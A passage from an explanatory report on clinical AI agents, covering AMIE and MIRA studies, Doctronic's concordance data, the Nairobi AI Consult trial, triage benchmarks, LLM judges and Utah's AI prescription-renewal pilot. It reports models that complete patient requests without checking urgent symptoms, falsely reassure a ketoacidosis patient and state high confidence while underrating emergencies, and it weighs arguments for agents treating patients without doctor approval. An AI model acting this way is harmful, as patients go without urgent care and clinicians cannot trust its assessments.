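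Patients need precise plans they can follow, but a vague plan is not necessarily wrong. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, said that many of AMIE's advantages came from precise and complete plans rather than clear differences in clinical correctness. A doctor who typed "start an antibiotic" lost marks in this study, though prescribing software in a clinic would have required the doctor to enter a drug and a dose. The gap in serious errors was smaller but is more informative about safety. At the third visit, 98 per cent of AMIE's plans and 89 per cent of the doctors' had no serious errors.

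The specialists graded the doctors, who worked in Canada and India, partly against British guidelines that the doctors could consult but did not necessarily use every day. The visits were one or two days apart even when the scenario covered months, which probably helped the doctors by giving them less time to forget the patient. Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE is not ready for clinical use.

The researchers also gave AMIE and the doctors a multiple-choice test on medicines. On the harder questions, with reference material available, AMIE answered 57.9 per cent correctly and the doctors 47.8 per cent. The test was harder than everyday prescribing because the researchers had picked questions that Google's model could not answer without the drug label. But AMIE still got about four in ten of the harder questions wrong, so an agent like it needs some way of recognising when a question is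 hard.

### What happens when the model is replaced

AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and MIRA on GPT-4o with o1-preview for planning. Newer models had replaced all three by the time the studies appeared. Liévin and colleagues tested whether the special architecture they had built for AMIE still helped with a newer model. It had substantially improved history-taking with the original model, but brought little or no improvement with Gemini 2.5 Flash in simulated consultations graded by software. GPT-5 and other general models also roughly matched AMIE on the medicines test, although the researchers gave them the relevant drug labels while AMIE had to find its own.

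The published scores therefore probably understate what a developer could build now. MIRA missed a quarter of pneumonias, for example, but a current model might well miss fewer.

The safety results do not carry over so easily to a new model. The specialist who found no dangerous interactions in 56 patients was checking one model's output. A better model will usually make fewer errors, but it may make different ones, and clinicians who have learned where the old version fails will not know where to look. A hospital that upgrades its agent needs to repeat at least part of the testing. The Decoder points out that the software connecting MIRA to a hospital's systems would not become obsolete in the same way. Its permissions and checks can stay in place when the model changes.

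### When an agent agrees with a clinician

Doctronic, the company whose system renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, studied 500 consecutive urgent care consultations with real patients from one week in March 2025 (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*). Each patient first described the problem to Doctronic in a text chat, and the system wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. GPT-4 compared the system's note with the clinician's and classed the leading diagnoses as matching in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plans as compatible in 99.2 per cent.

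These figures measure concordance, meaning how often the agent's decision matches a clinician's. Nobody followed the patients to find out whether the agent or the clinician was right, and Hayat and colleagues write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". The clinicians had also received Doctronic's note before the video call. A clinician who has just read "acute sinusitis" may ask fewer questions about anything else, so the note may have caused some of the agreement.

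Even two independent judges can agree and both be wrong. Suppose each patient has one correct diagnosis and the clinicians find it 90 per cent of the time. If the agent agrees with them in 81 per cent of cases, its own accuracy could be anywhere from 71 to 91 per cent. It would be 71 per cent if the agent repeated all their mistakes, and 91 per cent if it was right in every case they got wrong.

Two consultations in the study's appendix show that Doctronic and the clinician could be scored as agreeing despite important differences. A 66-year-old woman had a white coating in her throat, and Doctronic's note recorded no recent changes in her medication. The clinician learned that she had taken an antibiotic, a common cause of thrush, the week before. Both notes gave thrush as the diagnosis, so the case counted as a match although the agent had missed the likely cause. Another woman had a sore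 throat, which Doctronic thought was probably viral. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and treated the woman for it. GPT-4 still rated the plans as compatible, presumably because Doctronic's plan included an antibiotic if a test confirmed strep.

The third patient had pain in her side a week after finishing treatment for a urinary infection. Doctronic proposed urine tests and a scan, while the clinician advised ibuprofen and waiting. The physician who reviewed the disagreements preferred Doctronic's note, so this case lowered Doctronic's concordance even though it may have been more careful than the clinician. Of 97 disagreements, the physician judged Doctronic better in 35 and the clinician better in 9. Most of the rest were either the same diagnosis in different words or impossible to decide. But this physician was the only reviewer and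 could tell which notes came from the AI, and all the study's authors own shares in Doctronic.

Much larger studies can have the same weakness, because adding patients makes a figure more precise without making it a measure of correctness. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2 per cent of the time. The clinicians had access to the list when they chose, so the reviewers treat the figure as a measure of agreement with the AI, not of accuracy.

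### Results with real patients

The best evidence on patients' health comes from trials in Nairobi, at primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, checks the officers' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer decides what to do with the advice, so AI Consult is decision support and not a health agent. However, the trials show how much good advice from a language model affects patients' outcomes.

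*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an early version of the tool that gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. A later version ran automatically. In an early study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, Devex reports.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. They counted treatment as failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

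Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had AI Consult and in 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The uncertainty ranged from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not show a benefit. The plausible effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

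Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, in which expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the tool let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient and seems to have saved about 15 cents on antibiotics.

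The officers may have ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent. Officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases, and the experts thought their response unjustified in 72 per cent. No advice was carried out without an officer, so the trial cannot show whether an agent acting alone would have done better, though someone who favours autonomy could reasonably argue that it would. Such an agent would also have carried out the 42 pieces of advice, out of 1,000, that the experts judged unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

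Agweyu and colleagues suggest reasons why a real benefit might not have appeared. Penda already audits its clinics closely, treatment rarely failed in either group, and two weeks may be too short to see the effect of better care. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions.

Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Because the tool checked her notes, it depended on her examining the infant with a stethoscope first.

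Conversational agents have also been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories from 100 patients with urgent concerns at a primary care practice in Boston and discussed possible diagnoses with them. It had no access to their records. Its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors. According to Google Research, the conversations took place before the patients' appointments, so a doctor still saw everyone, and a safety supervisor watched the chats and could interrupt. The study shows that AMIE can usefully interview real patients under these conditions. It was not designed to show that patients do better with AMIE, since it had no comparison group and AMIE made no treatment decisions.

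Randomised trials are starting to fill this gap. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot used when patients move from primary care to a specialist. Google has announced a nationwide randomised study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Neither study lets an agent treat patients without a clinician involved.

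### "It outperforms doctors, so it may act alone"

One could argue from these results that health agents should be free to treat patients without a doctor's approval, because agents outperform doctors in tests, the tests reflect what doctors do, and patients should have whichever care is better.

The evidence that agents outperform doctors on these tests is fairly strong. The comparison groups were small and the interface probably held the doctors back, but newer models are likely to widen the lead. The claim that doctors diagnose better is therefore a weak argument against autonomy, at least when the facts of the case are already provided.

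It is much less clear that the tests reflect what doctors do. When MIRA requested an examination, it received findings that a Boston doctor had written down after pressing on the patient's abdomen. MIRA made its diagnoses without a doctor's approval, but it could not have made them without such examinations. An agent acting alone would have to rely on what the patient can report or measure at home. Some decisions need little more than that, and the simulations are a better guide for those.

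Better average care is also weaker support for letting agents act alone than it seems. Comparing an agent with a doctor cannot show whether the agent does better alone or with a doctor checking it, which is often the alternative. Averages also hide how errors are distributed. A model with a systematic weakness repeats the same error in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor with that weakness puts her own patients at risk. An agent could diagnose more accurately than most doctors and still be more dangerous if its rare errors were worse, or if it failed to notice when a case was beyond its ability.

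The developers of these systems expect doctors to oversee them. In TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), Jakob Kather, MIRA's senior author, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says final responsibility will always stay with physicians. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to begin with narrow, frequent tasks, such as checking which medicines a patient already takes, with a doctor reviewing the results.

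A defender of the argument might, with some justification, call this a double standard, because no state asks a newly qualified doctor for a randomised trial before she treats patients. Doctors also make mistakes every day, so requiring an agent to be perfect would be unreasonable. But the new doctor has spent years treating real patients while senior colleagues watched and corrected her, and examiners can assume that she shares most of the common sense of the people who trained her. An agent's equivalent would be a long period of supervised decisions on real patients, limited to one kind of task. By the same rule of thumb as before, about 3,000 consecutive cases without a serious harm would suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000. A company renewing common prescriptions could collect that many quite quickly, if somebody checks what happened to the patients.

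The argument for health agents is strongest where patients have no access to a suitable doctor. A patient in a county without a cardiologist may have to choose between using an agent and leaving her high blood pressure untreated for several months. An agent somewhat worse than a good doctor could still help her. A trial in such a place should compare the agent with the care patients there receive.

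## Whether agents assess patients as medicine requires

Comparing an agent with doctors shows which did better, but both may have skipped something that medicine requires. Researchers can also check an agent directly against medicine's written rules for assessing patients.

### What a health assessment standard contains

A health assessment standard specifies what a clinician must ask, examine, measure and act on when assessing a patient, and how urgently. Most standards begin with required questions, such as asking about allergies before prescribing an antibiotic. Some answers are warning signs, called red flags, that change what the clinician does next, whatever else the patient reports. For example, back pain is usually harmless, but a patient who also has numbness around the groin and trouble passing urine may have crushed nerves at the base of the spine and needs an urgent scan.

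Standards also cover the physical examination and the measurements to take. For symptoms that no instrument can measure, clinicians use validated questionnaires, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers have checked against full clinical assessments. The PHQ-9 for depression has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. If a patient scores above zero on the last one, about thoughts of death or self-harm, the clinician should ask further questions even if the total is low. Triage scales convert findings into a level of urgency. Many US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, to 5, for those who need only an examination.

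Specialist societies and public bodies combine these elements into guidelines for particular conditions. Whoever assesses the patient must also arrange follow-up, so that somebody reads the test results and the patient knows which symptoms to come back for.

### Chest pain as an example

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had chest tightness for an hour. A clinician asks when it began, what he was doing, whether it spreads to his arm, jaw or back, and whether he is sweating or short of breath. Sudden, tearing pain that goes through to the back may mean that the wall of the body's main artery is splitting. Under a 2021 guideline from US heart associations, a patient who may be having a heart attack should travel by ambulance, and staff should record and read a heart tracing (ECG) within ten minutes of arrival. Staff also measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.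 They usually repeat this test one to six hours later, because an early result can be normal even during a heart attack.

Many emergency departments then use the HEART score, which gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0 to 3 counts as low risk, and doctors can often send such patients home with a follow-up appointment. A conversation can supply only the history, age and risk factors. Even if all three score zero, the ECG and troponin could add 4 points, which is above the low-risk range. A chatbot therefore cannot use this score to establish that the man's risk is low, however well it questions him.

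Chest pain varies in urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) included a patient with new chest pain on exertion, who needed to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and one with tearing pain, who needed to go to an emergency department at once. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, sent the patient with tearing pain to the emergency department in all 32 runs.

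When an agent doesn't follow a standard like this, the remedy depends on the cause. The agent may be able to state the standard but fail to apply it, its developers may have trained or graded it on something else, or the standard may require abilities that software lacks.

### When the agent knows the standard but does not follow it

Applying a standard in a conversation is harder for an agent than stating it correctly when asked, partly because the agent has to notice what the patient has left out.

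Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots helped 1,298 adults in the UK assess medical scenarios between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, then named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots released that year (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. Participants using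 their usual methods chose the right action about as often and were better at naming a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant began with only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those the participant added more later. A doctor would have asked for the rest. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The participants also contributed to the poor results. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but many participants left it out of their answers. The participants were acting out a script, and someone in real pain might volunteer more or less information. All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether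 the gains of newer models will carry over to real users.

Models from mid-2026 still sometimes act before assessing the patient properly. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which Amazon released in July, tested ten models as primary care assistants for 1,200 simulated patients. Each model had 15 tools, for example to book appointments and request prescription refills, and instructions to ask clarifying questions when needed and escalate urgent cases. Conversations ran for up to 15 turns. Two of the ten models also graded every conversation from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on triage in 88 per cent of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 76 per cent, while the weakest models passed in 32 per cent. Agents often carried out an administrative request without checking whether the patient's symptoms were urgent.

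The models scored higher on safety. The four best passed on clinical safety in at least 98 per cent of conversations. In nearly all of their few serious failures, the agent recognised that a patient was suicidal but did not give the required crisis line number.

An agent can also recognise a dangerous condition and then reassure the patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it apparently ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements and test results, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to give the level of urgency as a single letter and could not ask follow-up questions. It chose too low a level in 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 per cent).

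Of the 33 errors, 28 came from a scenario about a severe asthma attack and five from one about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one response ChatGPT Health named ketoacidosis and warned that it could escalate, but also told the patient "You're not severely unstable now" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory results, where ChatGPT Health could cite normal values as reassuring. It made no such errors in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn arteries.

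According to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined this objection by giving the same cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models chose too low a triage level in 17 per cent of responses to the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50 per cent. It was 21 per cent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

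The 50 per cent figure makes the free answers look worse than most of them were. Every answer counted as an error recommended seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The graders had to reduce each answer's advice to one of four levels. A physician who audited a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and did not accept that the asthma patient necessarily needed to go to the emergency department.

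The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots send people with emergencies to the wrong place. But the objection is weaker for the asthma case with measurements, which included a raised carbon dioxide level. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests they are tiring. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of this case in 13 of 16 responses, while the newer models chose the emergency department every time when given the original prompt.

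Omissions are harder to notice than bad advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 written consultations in which Stanford primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated the benefit and harm of each. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so. In the mid-2026 results for 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

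Wu and colleagues caution that their grading was strict. They often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it, when a doctor reading the advice might well have supplied the missing step. This caution applies less to an agent that acts alone, because a test it doesn't order won't happen unless someone else notices the omission.

Better instructions can correct some of these failures. In Wu and colleagues' study, a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models but made the specialised clinical tools worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition is and how soon a clinician must see the patient. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90 per cent accuracy, the highest in their study, though in a single run.

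### When developers train or grade for something else

For years developers reported models' medical ability mainly as exam scores. Bean and colleagues gave the three chatbots 236 licensing exam questions on the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions, while fewer than 20 per cent of the participants using it got the matching scenario right. The exam questions included the kind of facts that participants often left out.

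The same problem can affect models trained to complete tasks. In *PatientAgentBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro met the standard for completing the patient's request in 100 per cent of conversations, but met the standard for triage in only 36 per cent. Training that rewards completing requests would produce this pattern, though a benchmark cannot show the cause. If a patient asks for an appointment next week and mentions chest pain, the agent should assess how urgent the pain is rather than just book the appointment.

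OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is closer to clinical standards than an exam is. Physicians wrote grading criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, such as whether the reply seeks missing information and recommends urgent care when needed. According to Vatanparvar and colleagues, only 14 per cent of the criteria can be reused in other conversations, so extending the benchmark takes a lot of physicians' time. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, adds deliberately difficult cases and has physicians agree on the criteria. The criteria in *PatientAgentBench* apply to every conversation, so new cases take less work to add, but more is left to the grader's judgement.

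OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, performed about as well on these benchmarks as the company's leading models. OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with the model's replies, reviewing 3,500 replies in total. The panel rated the model's replies higher and found that they missed fewer warning signs and less often failed to ask for context.

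This is good evidence that the newer model writes better replies, judged on criteria that resemble medical standards. But OpenAI ran the comparison, and typing a reply to a stranger is only a small part of how doctors assess patients. A panel that reads replies also cannot see what the patient does next. Bean and colleagues' participants often had the right answer on the screen and did not use it. If developers train a model to write replies that physicians like, they may get thorough, well-written text that a frightened person cannot use to decide what to do.

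### How one language model grades another

Paying physicians to read every answer would cost too much, so most of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The judge receives the conversation and a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each one. In HealthBench, each criterion carries points. A reply about chest pain might earn 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose 6 for suggesting that he drive himself. An ordinary program then adds up the points and divides by the maximum. Wu and colleagues used two models, one to match each recommended action to the physicians' list and another to correct the first model's mistakes.

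*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, lists several biases in LLM judges. They may give higher scores to the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from a related model. Researchers can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one, or combining several judges.

To measure agreement between judges and clinicians, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

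κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If nearly all answers are safe, two graders who mark almost everything "safe" will usually agree, even if they noticed different things. Suppose they agree on 90 per cent of answers and would agree on 80 per cent by chance. Kappa is then 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5, meaning they achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

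Some judges do well on this measure. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with three physicians on 1,410 labels and found an average kappa of 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 between the physicians themselves. Judges are weaker when they must notice an omission without such a list. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models matched clinicians' labels 98 per cent of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68 per cent on whether content was missing and 70 per cent on how much harm could follow. Those models are older and current ones may do better, but the comparison still suggests that physicians should list the required actions before a model grades anything, especially since omissions cause most of the severe errors.

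Judges can also disagree widely with one another. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five small and medium-sized models scored 2,849 medical answers for several kinds of harm. One model's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were twice the panel's average, while another's scores for factual errors were less than half the average. The researchers used the median of the five scores to limit the effect of any one judge, which a benchmark with a single judge cannot do.

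*PatientAgentBench* used its two highest-ranked models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as judges. They were not shown which model had produced each conversation, but they may still have scored a familiar style more highly. Vatanparvar and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of eight clinicians on 75 conversations. The scores were within one point of each other in 79 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the criterion, but a one-point difference can separate a fail (2) from a pass (3). The clinicians had also practised beforehand and discussed their disagreements with the judges, so agreement would probably be lower with clinicians who had not.

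Even perfect agreement would not show that the rubric is right. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that several measures may agree because they share the same bias. A judge that has learned from medical texts may well share the habits of the physicians who check it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a related problem when their physician re-examined 15 disputed answers. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what each answer recommended, so the judges had mostly read the answers correctly. But the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of the 15.

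### When the standard needs a clinician in the room

Many standards assume that whoever assesses the patient can touch, see and hear them. A chatbot cannot record an ECG or press on a painful abdomen, however well it is trained. In testing, the hospital agent MIRA instead requested findings that a doctor had already recorded.

The ChatGPT Health study suggests how much missing findings can reduce accuracy. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health chose the right level of care in 66 per cent of responses when it had measurements and test results, but in only 5 per cent when it had just the symptoms and history. In nearly all the other cases, it sent the patient to a doctor unnecessarily. This is sensible for one patient whom nobody has examined, but a health service would struggle if millions of people received the same advice. The newer models that Fraile Navarro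 and colleagues tested were also about 10 to 12 points less accurate without measurements.

An agent can ask the patient to do part of the examination. About 60 per cent of the newer models' free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient could check or report, for example to go to hospital if a glucose reading was above a certain level. This is close to what a nurse does on the telephone, and it works if the patient has a glucose meter and can use it. But the nurse can also hear that someone is too breathless to finish a sentence. A family doctor may take a mild complaint seriously because they know the patient never complains, and medical records rarely contain that kind of knowledge.

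Some patients cannot describe their condition. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used messages from other people for some cases, such as marked confusion, because the patient was unlikely to start the conversation. The chatbots it tested reported high confidence in 95.6 per cent of the available ratings, including all 23 cases in which they rated an emergency as less urgent than it was. A clinic therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated confidence to decide when to pass a case to a clinician. It would be safer to list in advance the complaints that need an examination and have the agent arrange one whenever a patient reports any of them.

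### Clinicians also depart from guidelines

A defender of health agents can reply that doctors do not meet these standards either. A 2003 study by Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues found that adults in 12 US metropolitan areas received about 55 per cent of recommended care, based on several hundred measures drawn largely from guidelines. In its trial, MIRA followed treatment guidelines far more often than the doctors did. Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write plans for cases from their benchmark. The physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still lower than the leading models working alone.

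This reply refutes the argument that an agent must follow every standard before anyone may use it. If a patient's usual clinic would miss half of the recommended steps, an agent that misses a quarter could be an improvement. Whether it is depends on which steps the agent misses, because forgetting a cholesterol test is much less serious than forgetting to ask about black stools. Doctors' low rates of following standards are also partly due to lack of time, whereas an agent usually has time to ask another question.

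Departing from a guideline is sometimes good judgement. Guidelines usually deal with one disease at a time, and a patient with five diseases may be worse off if a doctor follows all five guidelines. The dizzy 72-year-old woman might accept slightly high blood pressure to avoid falling. A patient close to death may not want a test whose result would change nothing. A benchmark that counts every departure as an error would penalise these decisions, and developers who train on it could produce an agent that follows guidelines even when doing so harms the patient.

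Whether a departure from a guideline is judgement or error usually depends on the reason for it. The woman's doctor can point to something about her that the guideline did not take into account. ChatGPT Health justified not sending the patient with ketoacidosis to hospital by saying that she was alert and some of her blood results were normal. But patients with early ketoacidosis are often alert, and their blood can be too acidic even when their potassium is normal. A clinic could require its agent to record each required step it skips and the fact about the patient that justified skipping it. The recorded reason may not be what produced the agent's decision, but a clinician can at least check whether it is a good one.

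## Delegating a medical act: AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system would begin renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. The system comes from Doctronic, the company that compared its notes with clinicians' in 500 urgent care consultations.

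### Delegation and clerical work

Delegating a decision means letting someone else make it while remaining answerable for delegating it. A doctor delegates when she lets a nurse adjust a patient's insulin under a written protocol, because the nurse reads the glucose levels and chooses the dose. Automating a clerical task, such as a pharmacy refill, is different because a person has already made the decision and the machine only carries it out.

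Errors in the two kinds of work are also found differently. A supervisor can find a clerical error by comparing the result with the instruction, for example when a label reads 50 milligrams and the doctor ordered 5. To find an error in a delegated decision, she has to look at the patient. A renewal can match the old prescription exactly and still be wrong for a patient such as the dizzy 72-year-old woman, so renewing a prescription is a medical decision, though usually an easy one.

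Doctronic and the state have each described prescription renewal as both administrative and medical work. In the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the company refers to delegating "repetitive administrative tasks" and, a few pages later, to performing a function that physicians now perform. The office's web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes renewals as administrative work, although the state's announcement had referred to medical decisions.

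### From request to pharmacy

The office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives specific rules for a limited time so that companies can test products under supervision. The Doctronic agreement has the word "draft" in its title, but the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, for 12 months. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against these renewals. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), weeks before the announcement on 6 January.

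A patient first creates an account and proves her identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard for identity checks. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name. If it cannot read the label or match the name, the process ends. Doctronic next checks Surescripts, a national network with records of filled prescriptions. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now*.

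The system then questions the patient by text. The agreement lists eight things that it must establish:

1. the exact name of the drug, the dose, how often she takes it and by what route
2. the condition it is for
3. whether it is working
4. any new side effects
5. possible interactions with her other medicines and supplements
6. recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests that the drug calls for
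7. her allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

A careful doctor would ask roughly the same questions, and many clinics probably ask fewer when they renew a prescription. But the answers come from the patient and pharmacy records. The dizzy woman would probably mention her dizziness when asked about side effects. If she has got used to it and answers no, the procedure doesn't require anyone to measure her blood pressure, lying or standing.

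If the answers satisfy the guidelines, the system authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. It has to pass the case to a doctor when the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video before getting more.

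### The drugs and the three phases

The original list of permitted drugs has 192 entries. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids, and many entries, such as vitamins, melatonin and hay fever tablets, could do little harm. It also includes birth control pills and common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A few of the drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can kill a patient whose condition has changed since the last prescription. Another is flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a fatal one in people with damaged hearts.

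Under the signed agreement, doctors do less checking as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it (prior review). For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor checks every renewal afterwards (retrospective review). After that, doctors check between 5 and 10 per cent of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and Mondaq both omit the retrospective review of all renewals and, contrary to the signed terms, have 10 per cent sampling begin straight after the first 250 patients.

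Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its system, but it does not have to meet a minimum rate. Utah set stricter terms in a later pilot with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion must exceed 98 per cent agreement over the first 250 requests and then reach 99 per cent over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

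The state has since made it harder for Doctronic to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase 2. This is an improvement, because Doctronic could renew 250 prescriptions for hay fever tablets correctly and still make mistakes with blood thinners.

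### Results from the first five months

In May the state published figures from phase 1, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent. They considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent review, Fierce Healthcare reports.

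The published data also include a higher agreement figure of 97 per cent, which counts a recommended renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors found it so. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had objected as often as the first, about 8 more in every 100 recommendations would have drawn an objection.

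The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about black stools, the doctor reading the summary would not learn about them either. So the 91 per cent again measures agreement between the doctors and the system, based on the system's own account of the patient.

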